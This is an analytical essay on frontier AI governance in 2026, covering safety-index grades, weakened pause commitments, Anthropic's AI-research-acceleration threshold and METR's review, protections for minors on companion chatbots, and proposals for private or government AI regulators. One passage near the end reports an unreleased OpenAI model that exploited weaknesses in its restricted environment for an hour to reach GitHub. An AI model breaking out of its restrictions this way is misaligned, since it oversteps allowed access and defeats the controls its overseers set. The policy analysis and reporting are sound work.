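The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader assessment, covering nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It collected evidence for the index up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

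| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

No company did well on "existential safety", which covers plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI. The reviewers also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and they wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to overrule its safety advisory group. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. The institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai, both original signatories at Seoul, to publish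 full safety frameworks.

The grades combine facts with judgments about what a responsible company should do. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The panel includes several prominent advocates of stricter controls, and the institute keeps each panelist's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Small differences in score therefore mean little. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is more convincing, especially since Wang and colleagues also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google near the top using a very different method.

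### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous limit. Some now make their promises depend on what competitors do.

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

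The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good when people can easily get around it. If a rival's model already gives detailed help with a cyberattack, an attacker whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's instead. This argument is good when the two models are equally capable, but much weaker when both are above the same broad threshold and OpenAI's is better at planning the attack. OpenAI would decide which situation it was in.

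Staying stricter than the worst competitor is also a low standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be stricter than its rival. The condition about severe harm is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI would have to apply it while losing customers to the rival.

Anthropic's change went further. Its 2023 policy promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026. Besides pointing to competitors "blazing ahead" (quoted in the first section), Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also doubted that any single company could achieve the strongest security measures in its earlier plan. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed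 both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's new policy separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. In the current text, Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In exchange, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

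Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. Chris Painter of METR, who read a draft of version 3.0, told *Time* that without firm thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic has a point that a promise is worth little if the company will abandon it under pressure, and announcing the change was better than quietly breaking it. But an unconditional guarantee was valuable because it would have held even when rivals behaved badly. Once several leading developers make their restraint depend on others, the least careful capable competitor can give all of them a reason to relax it. xAI and DeepSeek both earned failing grades, so such competitors already exist.

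### Anthropic's threshold and METR's review

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because models that rapidly improve themselves could advance faster than the company's ability to understand and control them. AI meets this threshold if, for example, Anthropic sees or expects to see its models improve at twice the baseline pace, so that two years of ordinary progress take one, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

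Anthropic had revised this threshold since its previous risk report, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). The revision didn't necessarily weaken the threshold, but the timing invites suspicion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change their thresholds after crossing them. Mowshowitz often criticizes the companies but credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing a lot of information, some of it alarming.

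In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. At that speed, a year of progress at the old pace takes about 185 days, compared with 182.5 days at exactly two. The public statement described the estimate accurately but suggested that it was further below two than it was.

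METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group* (2026). Still, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that they hadn't.

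By October the evidence for a doubling was stronger. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis produced an estimate of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

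A few days later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion for different reasons in documents for its planned stock market listing. On October 26 it had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

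Securities law may have done as much as METR to make this decision public, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. METR published its findings only five days before the November 10 filing, and we can't tell whether securities law or METR's findings mattered more.

#### What METR could see and publish

METR's access to Anthropic's internal information improved considerably during 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. For the study of research speed, METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data, including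 benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR controlled its own conclusions.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

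Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. In the Oxford model of an AI race, firms took more risks when they knew how close their rivals were, and details of how a company speeds up its research could also help a rival catch up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from criticism by anyone outside METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. That would let public officials check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

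METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. It also depends on the companies' invitations, so a company that disliked one review could decline the next.

Outside access mainly helps with timely detection. Without METR, readers of the August report couldn't have known how close the private estimate was to two. Even with METR's access, most of them learned this more than three months after the models were in use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability in which an outside body can observe conduct, demand an explanation and impose consequences. METR could observe Anthropic's conduct and, to some extent, demand an explanation, but it could not penalize the company for what it found. Rost also describes voluntary commitments by AI labs as the weakest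 institutional design of six for governing AI, though this is one analyst's judgment.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to stop when the threshold is met. Under the policy, it plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by employees and other AI systems, do more ambitious security research, and test its models more systematically. These steps could be very useful, but they burden Anthropic much less than the pause it promised in 2023.

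### Companion chatbots and minors

AI companies also have to decide whether to let children use companion chatbots, which play a consistent character and may act as a friend or romantic partner. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Long, emotional conversations keep users coming back, so a company that limits these conversations may lose business.

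Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, accepted users from the age of 13. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. When the suit became public, Character.AI announced new protections for minors and a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line. Two Texas families sued in December, and within days the company described a separate model for teenagers and promised tools for parents.

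OpenAI also added protections for teenagers after a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued the company over his death. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and introduced them at the end of September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. Some teenagers use ChatGPT as a companion, though it isn't mainly a companion app.

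Meta restricted its chatbots under pressure from the press. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage and began training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

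California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and they must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for the user. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company whose failure injured 100,000 users could owe $100 million. But the duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives it little reason to find out how old its users are.

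Two weeks after the governor signed Senate Bill 243, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18, which the law didn't require. The company was also facing several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and two senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, so the law was probably only one of the reasons. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban cost it less than it would have cost an app that depended on teenagers.

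In each of these cases, the main changes came after a lawsuit, a news investigation or the threat of a law. The companies may already have been working on some of them, since a product change can take months, but voluntary restraint alone can't easily explain the timing. Lawsuits can work here because there are identifiable victims whose families can sue. They are much less useful against the risks in the frontier safety frameworks, which aim to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. They are also slow to reveal harm. By July 2026, wrongful-death claims against AI companies had multiplied, according to the Future of Life Institute, with Google among the defendants.

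The companies' rules for teenagers had become more similar by early 2026, but each company had written its own. No industry body inspected them, and a teenager who could no longer chat on Character.AI could try a smaller app with weaker checks. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure that would write common rules into California law.

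## Proposals for government-supervised private regulators of AI

By the summer of 2026 the federal government was already influencing when some frontier models went on sale, though it had no settled procedure. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then made significant changes to its next model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these demands excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. Officials lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations.

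The official policy was much milder. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to qualify. That part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model.

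A developer could therefore follow the voluntary policy and still have its model blocked. Complaints about this helped build support for a proposed private regulator that a federal agency would supervise.

### One body on the FINRA model

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on July 14, proposed an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the assessment had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the US market.

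Because "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, a developer could comply by handing over a finished model two days before release, which the 60-day rule imagined in the first section would not allow. Hassabis also doesn't specify who would decide that the assessment had proved effective, or by when. Without a deadline, companies that benefit from the voluntary stage can keep finding reasons to extend it. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, objected that the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

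Hassabis went further than most industry proposals by suggesting that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. He wanted it running within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published three weeks before the essay, proposes a similar body called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Annual audits would at first check whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. The FARO would add audits of the models themselves once it had standards for them. In the early years, a company with a weak framework could pass easily, much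 as chemical makers could get a certificate for good procedures while their emissions stayed high.

The Trump administration was considering its own version, an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and in July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The president had not yet seen it. According to Claims Journal, it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The SEC has more experience supervising private regulators than any other agency, but none judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

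### Thomas's detailed design

Most of these proposals leave out the details that determine whether a self-regulatory organization can restrain its members. Thomas (2026) tries to supply them in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Under this proposal, a federal law would require any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations) to join the organization. The supervising agency would update this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas would build the agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

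The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. In his first article, in April, Thomas proposed giving every member company a seat. He now wants the members to elect the industry governors, so that any one company has less power to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones.

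This last rule gives the industry more power than its share of the seats would. On a board with 12 independent governors and ten from industry, five industry governors could block any independent candidate by withholding their votes. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and the rule would probably produce them, but it would also tend to exclude people who had harshly criticized the companies. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but couldn't install one whom the industry had rejected.

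Thomas is more demanding about rules. He expects a self-regulator to write only the minimum the law requires, so his proposal would let the agency request a rule on a particular subject, set a deadline, and impose its own rule if the response was late or inadequate. This combines the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's power to order the body that regulates the electric grid to propose a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite the rules of the organizations it supervises.

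Examiners would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Even a model that a company used only internally would have to pass safety tests. If a company disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to settle, and if that failed, the dispute would go to a formal hearing, with appeals to the board, the agency and a federal court. The private body would handle lighter penalties such as extra testing, and the agency would handle suspensions and large fines.

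To pay for this, Thomas proposes a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1% on $400 billion in annual spending would raise $400 million a year. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so this would pay for 400 engineers, with nothing left for other expenses. The levy is meant to keep the body from depending on any single developer, but Google sells computing power and also trains frontier models, so it would be both a large contributor and a regulated firm. A compulsory levy would at least prevent a company from withholding money after a bad inspection.

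Compulsory membership would give the body good coverage of American developers and make it very hard for them to leave. Thomas also expects members to support enforcement because they want the body to scrutinize their rivals. Nasdaq's history suggests this is half right, since dealers there wanted action against small firms but not against their own pricing convention. An AI body would probably act quickly against a member that released a model early and took customers from the others. It would have much less reason to act if every member found the same test inconvenient, so the supervising agency would need to step in.

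### A government regulator on the aviation model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government itself to make the final decision. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to airplanes and calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a computing threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk. It would have this power from the first day, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews.

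The two plans otherwise have a lot in common. Amodei would let private organizations test models if the government authorized and inspected them, and Hassabis would have his proposed organization work with federal agencies and national laboratories. The plans differ mainly over who stops a model that fails testing. In Amodei's plan, a public official could stop it without first persuading a board that includes the developer's competitors and perhaps the developer itself.

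The proposals also differ in how much outsiders would learn. Anthropic's legislative proposal, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes it, would have independent evaluators publish their reviews of a developer's risk report. An evaluator could challenge the developer's conclusions and its reasons for redacting information. Under Google's plan, the audit reports would stay confidential, so the public would have to trust the FARO to act on them.

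The usual argument against a government regulator is that it would be slow and couldn't afford the staff. Thomas acknowledges that Congress could exempt an agency from ordinary pay and rulemaking procedures and fund it with industry fees, but argues that in practice Congress gives these advantages only to private bodies. This is somewhat overstated, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself with fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale. But its salaries are far below $1 million, and a public agency that offered an engineer that much would have trouble defending it in Congress.

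### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different structure called "regulatory markets". The government would license several private regulators for the same field, and each company would have to choose one but could later switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, which would give them a reason to invent better ways of testing and monitoring. In his April article, Thomas objected that the government could check the regulators' results only by developing and running its own tests, which would duplicate their work.

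*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this idea but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license the private bodies. A developer that met one body's standards and passed its annual audits would be immune from lawsuits over harm users caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's network, for example, the hospital couldn't sue the developer for negligence. It could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the model had escaped from the developer's computers and done the damage.

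Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Nobody can sue the phone company over a swindler's call, and a developer can hardly foresee everything people might do with a general-purpose intelligence. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary misuse, but a developer can train its model to refuse a request for help with a pathogen, which a phone company can't do with its network. Ball offers some compromises, such as ending the immunity at $500 million of damage, or having a certificate create only a presumption that the developer had been careful, which a victim could try to disprove.

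The plan's success would depend on how much developers feared being sued. Immunity is valuable against claims a company could pay, but it matters less for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company with or without a lawsuit. The reward is therefore weakest for the risks that most concern frontier regulators.

California has passed a much weaker version. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, sponsored Senate Bill 813. An early draft would have let licensed "independent verification organizations" give legal protection to the AI companies they approved. By June 2026 the bill instead created a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI.

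The final bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, leaves out the commission and the two levels of standards. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designating verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 the state has not designated any organizations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

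Senate Bill 813 may help buyers and courts tell competent auditors from incompetent ones. But it gives developers little reason to hold back a profitable model, because they can decline the audit or release the model even after an unfavorable one.

### Would companies choose the laxest body?

A company that can choose its regulator may choose the least strict one, as General Motors threatened to do when the NYSE had a stricter voting rule than rival exchanges. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider credit ratings the closest parallel. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that offered the best rating. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities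 to which it gave its top rating in 2006, according to the federal inquiry into the crisis. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of that figure, so it doesn't measure how much shopping for ratings mattered.

Nguyen and colleagues use the comparison with credit ratings to criticize industry funding in general, but it fits competing bodies much better than a single one. FINRA's members pay for it and have no alternative, so it can't lose a large brokerage to a more lenient rival. The problem could also be worse for AI than for credit ratings. Investors who relied on a bad rating lost money, so they had some reason to check it, but the people harmed by a dangerous model may never have used it or heard of the body that approved it.

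California's law addresses part of the problem by letting a verification organization take money from the company it assesses only if the payment doesn't depend on the result. This would stop a developer from asking three auditors for an opinion and paying only the one with the most favorable answer. It wouldn't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year, so an auditor with a few very large clients would still have a reason to please them.

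Ball proposes a group penalty. If a private body negligently ignored its members' failures, the government could withdraw its license, and every company it had certified would lose its immunity. Careful companies would therefore avoid a body that also certified careless ones. Like nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, members would be exposed to the consequences of each other's failures, which would give them a reason to report each other's breaches.

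The strength of this incentive depends on numbers that nobody knows yet. Suppose immunity is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and a lenient body would save it $30 million a year in testing and delays. If the developer would go without immunity for one year after its regulator lost its license, the lenient body is the better choice unless it adds more than 15 percentage points to the yearly chance of that happening. If the developer would have to wait five years, the threshold falls to 3 points. Ball doesn't set a waiting period, so a company whose regulator had lost its license could apply to another at once, unless the bodies had agreed to turn such companies away, as the American stock markets did in 1994.

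Thomas also argues that the group penalty works poorly in small bodies. Ball hopes that specialized bodies will form for particular kinds of AI, and some of these might have only two or three members. A developer with few fellow members faces little pressure from them, and in a body with one member the group penalty is just an ordinary penalty. Thomas would require a minimum number of members. But in a very large body, withdrawing the license would punish many innocent companies at once. A government that hesitated to expel one big brokerage would probably hesitate even more to strip half the AI industry of its legal protection. Ball accepts that the penalty is blunt and would suit only serious misconduct, so a body could be moderately lax for years with little risk of losing its license.

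The specialized evaluators that the Cato Institute essay favors would give companies less choice of evaluator. Each would work under an agency with expertise in its field, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for hacking risks and the health department for biological ones. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set the common minimum standard. A general-purpose model would presumably need to satisfy the evaluators for every risk it posed, so a developer couldn't avoid the biological tests by choosing a cybersecurity evaluator. If a field had several evaluators, the developer could still look for the easiest one.

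A simpler remedy is for the government to assign evaluators to companies. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to new securities, but the final law left the decision to the SEC, which did not adopt the system. Assigned evaluators would have no reason to please a client, but they would also have less reason to improve their methods, and the main argument for competition was that it would encourage such improvement.

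### Reaching foreign and open-weight models

A rule that binds only American companies could send customers to developers who ignore it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis would apply his framework to every frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. While participation is voluntary, the framework covers only developers who choose to take part. Even once participation became mandatory, the government would need someone within its jurisdiction to hold responsible.

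Thomas would put the duty on American intermediaries. For a foreign model that runs on its developer's servers, a law would bar cloud companies, resellers and businesses from offering access unless the private regulator had certified the American version. The foreign developer would have no vote on the rules. Thomas compares this to foreign companies listing on American exchanges under rules they didn't help write. Full membership might also involve examining the hacking abilities of rivals' models, and he thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company do that to an American model.

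An open-weight model is harder to control, because its developer may have no presence in the country and no reason to apply for anything. Thomas proposes that the government agency test such models at public expense and keep a registry of those that pass. A company that deployed one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. If the model failed, someone could submit a corrected version and pay for the new test.

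These rules would protect the regulated companies better than they would protect the public. Banks and hospitals buy AI through suppliers the government can find, so a foreign developer couldn't easily win their business by skipping the tests. Thomas reasonably points out that business customers account for most use. But a person who wants help with a pathogen can download an unregistered model and run it on a private computer. The intermediary rules might therefore keep American developers from abandoning a common standard while doing little about some of the misuse the standard is meant to prevent. Kahn adds that a foreign government could build a dangerous model for its own military without needing access to the American market.

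Ball's voluntary plan depends on the value of legal immunity. Immunity is worth little to a foreign developer with no American assets for a court to seize. It could be very attractive to an American developer of open-weight models, since Ball expects courts to treat such companies harshly for failing to take precautions that only a closed model allows. But such a developer often can't monitor how people use its model or stop them from removing its safeguards. Ball suggests that open-weight models could have separate standards. These might be sensible, or they might be the easiest way for developers to get a lenient regulator. California's law doesn't require either kind of developer to do anything.

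A government regulator on the aviation model would also have trouble with model weights already on the internet. Google's long-term answer is for governments to recognize each other's approvals, so that a model the FARO had verified could be sold in other countries without a second test. This would save developers money and might draw more countries into the system. It would also attract developers to the country with the weakest tests, unless all the governments applied similar ones.

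### Capture and the protection of incumbents

Critics of Hassabis's plan immediately pointed to FINRA's low fines and its dependence on the brokers who pay for it. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner thought conflicts of interest made self-regulation unworkable. Thomas relies mainly on the board to prevent capture, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because the public members' interests can shift over time. Nguyen's group would instead use money from outside the industry to define "safe" and "tested", have AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and have research and civil rights organizations carry out the evaluations.

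Dividing the work this way would keep a company from lowering the standard by threatening to cut the budget for writing it. Nguyen and colleagues also want each developer to promise both funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in the same multiyear agreement. METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on invitations, and such an agreement would make it much harder to exclude an evaluator after a critical report. The plan still needs neutral funding, most obviously from Congress. Thomas prefers industry funding partly because he considers congressional funding unstable.

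Large companies may also use the rules against smaller ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to handle a complicated certification process, while a startup might not. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. But a fixed threshold based on computing catches more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. Ball notes that such thresholds would also have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. He would regulate whole companies rather than individual models.

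Someone will have to keep adjusting the boundary, and the proposals differ on who should do it. Hassabis would let the standards body choose the benchmarks that determine who is regulated. Thomas gives this power to the government agency, because existing members could otherwise set a boundary that suited them. Thomas's choice is better, because a board with developers on it shouldn't decide which competitors have to submit their models to it.

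Companies can also gain an advantage by influencing which problems the regulator considers, a criticism that Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes of the FARO proposal. All the single-body plans focus on national security and catastrophic risks. There is a good argument for a narrow remit, since a body that also handled jobs, copyright and privacy would need very different expertise. Google would leave those subjects to existing laws, some of which it wants to amend. The public may still resent a regulator that examines the dangers companies talk about most and ignores the ones people notice at work.

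### Are the tests good enough?

A regulator can hold back a model fairly only if its tests distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that nobody can do this reliably yet. Models soon score near the maximum on a benchmark, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a model may change after the test. In California, business groups called the supply of qualified AI auditors "virtually non-existent" in 2025.

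Kahn describes an example that OpenAI gave in July 2026. The company was trying out a powerful unreleased model internally, in a restricted environment without general internet access. When instructed to post a result on GitHub, the model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the restrictions until it could. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the risks of such long tasks, so OpenAI paused the deployment and developed new safeguards. A 30-day review that used the old evaluations might well have approved the model.

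Hassabis would update the tests about every three months at first and eventually have the standards body write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and labeling early results as provisional. The provisional label would accurately reflect the state of the science, but process certification could prove as disappointing as it did in the chemical industry. It might work better in AI if auditors could also monitor models in use and report what they found to someone with the power to intervene.

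The weakness of tests is a better reason to make modest claims about their results than to wait for better tests. A test that catches only half of the dangerous models can still justify holding back the ones it catches, as long as it rarely flags a safe one. The greater risk is that a company treats a pass as proof of safety and relaxes its other precautions, or uses it as a defense in court. Legal immunity for companies that pass therefore seems premature, and California's decision to treat an audit as evidence rather than as grounds for immunity was probably wise.

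### Constitutional limits

One objection in American law to a private regulator with real power is the private nondelegation doctrine. A court relied on it when it stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case, and the Cato Institute notes that the private body regulating horse racing has faced similar challenges. To address this objection, Thomas's design requires the agency to approve every rule and hear appeals. The Cato essay proposes closer federal control over decisions to block a release.

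Such review takes time, which could be expensive for a company with a finished model or dangerous if the model is already in use. The Cato essay suggests that Congress set deadlines for the agency, choose in advance which court hears appeals, and decide whether a company may deploy a model with temporary safeguards while it waits. These details would determine much of the regulator's power, because a developer that could sell a model throughout a year of appeals might earn most of the profit from a breach before it was penalized.

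The second objection would be much harder to satisfy. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Under that clause, people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed by the president, usually with the Senate's approval, or by someone in government whom Congress has authorized to appoint them. FINRA's examiners and rule writers are private employees. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made this argument in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA. The argument is one side's legal position, not a ruling, and FINRA and its predecessor have operated for more than eighty years. But if the Supreme Court accepted it, an AI regulator modeled on FINRA might be unconstitutional even with a supervising agency's approval.

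Amodei's government regulator would largely avoid both problems, since appointed officials would block the models and private testers would only advise those officials. Voluntary bodies are also fairly safe because they don't force anyone to obey.

### A politicized supervisor

Thomas and Morgan disagree most directly about independence from the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that any supervising agency will now follow the party in power, so he proposes protecting the private board instead. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Morgan argues that the Constitution forbids people to exercise federal power without answering to the president. Protecting the board from political pressure therefore makes it easier to challenge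 in court.

A president could pressure the supervising agency to hold back a model from a company they dislike, or to rush through one from a political ally. According to Kahn, the Trump administration has already replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

Thomas would limit the agency to the risks named in the law, require public comment and written reasons for its decisions, and let companies challenge them in court. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favoritism. These measures would help a company that the agency treated unfairly, but they would do less when the agency chose not to act, because the people at risk from a model may not know that the agency ignored a warning. The SEC's long delay over Nasdaq shows that an agency can have ample legal power and not use it.

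Fully implementing any compulsory plan requires an act of Congress, and one of the pending bills could supply the backstop if it passed. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president use the Defense Production Act, which allows some agreements among competitors for national defense, to protect a voluntary AI body from antitrust suits. CAISI could approve the body's guidelines, and the government could refuse to buy from companies that ignored them. This would give the body a supervisor and a modest penalty from the beginning. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic instead began planning a body without government oversight.

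## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

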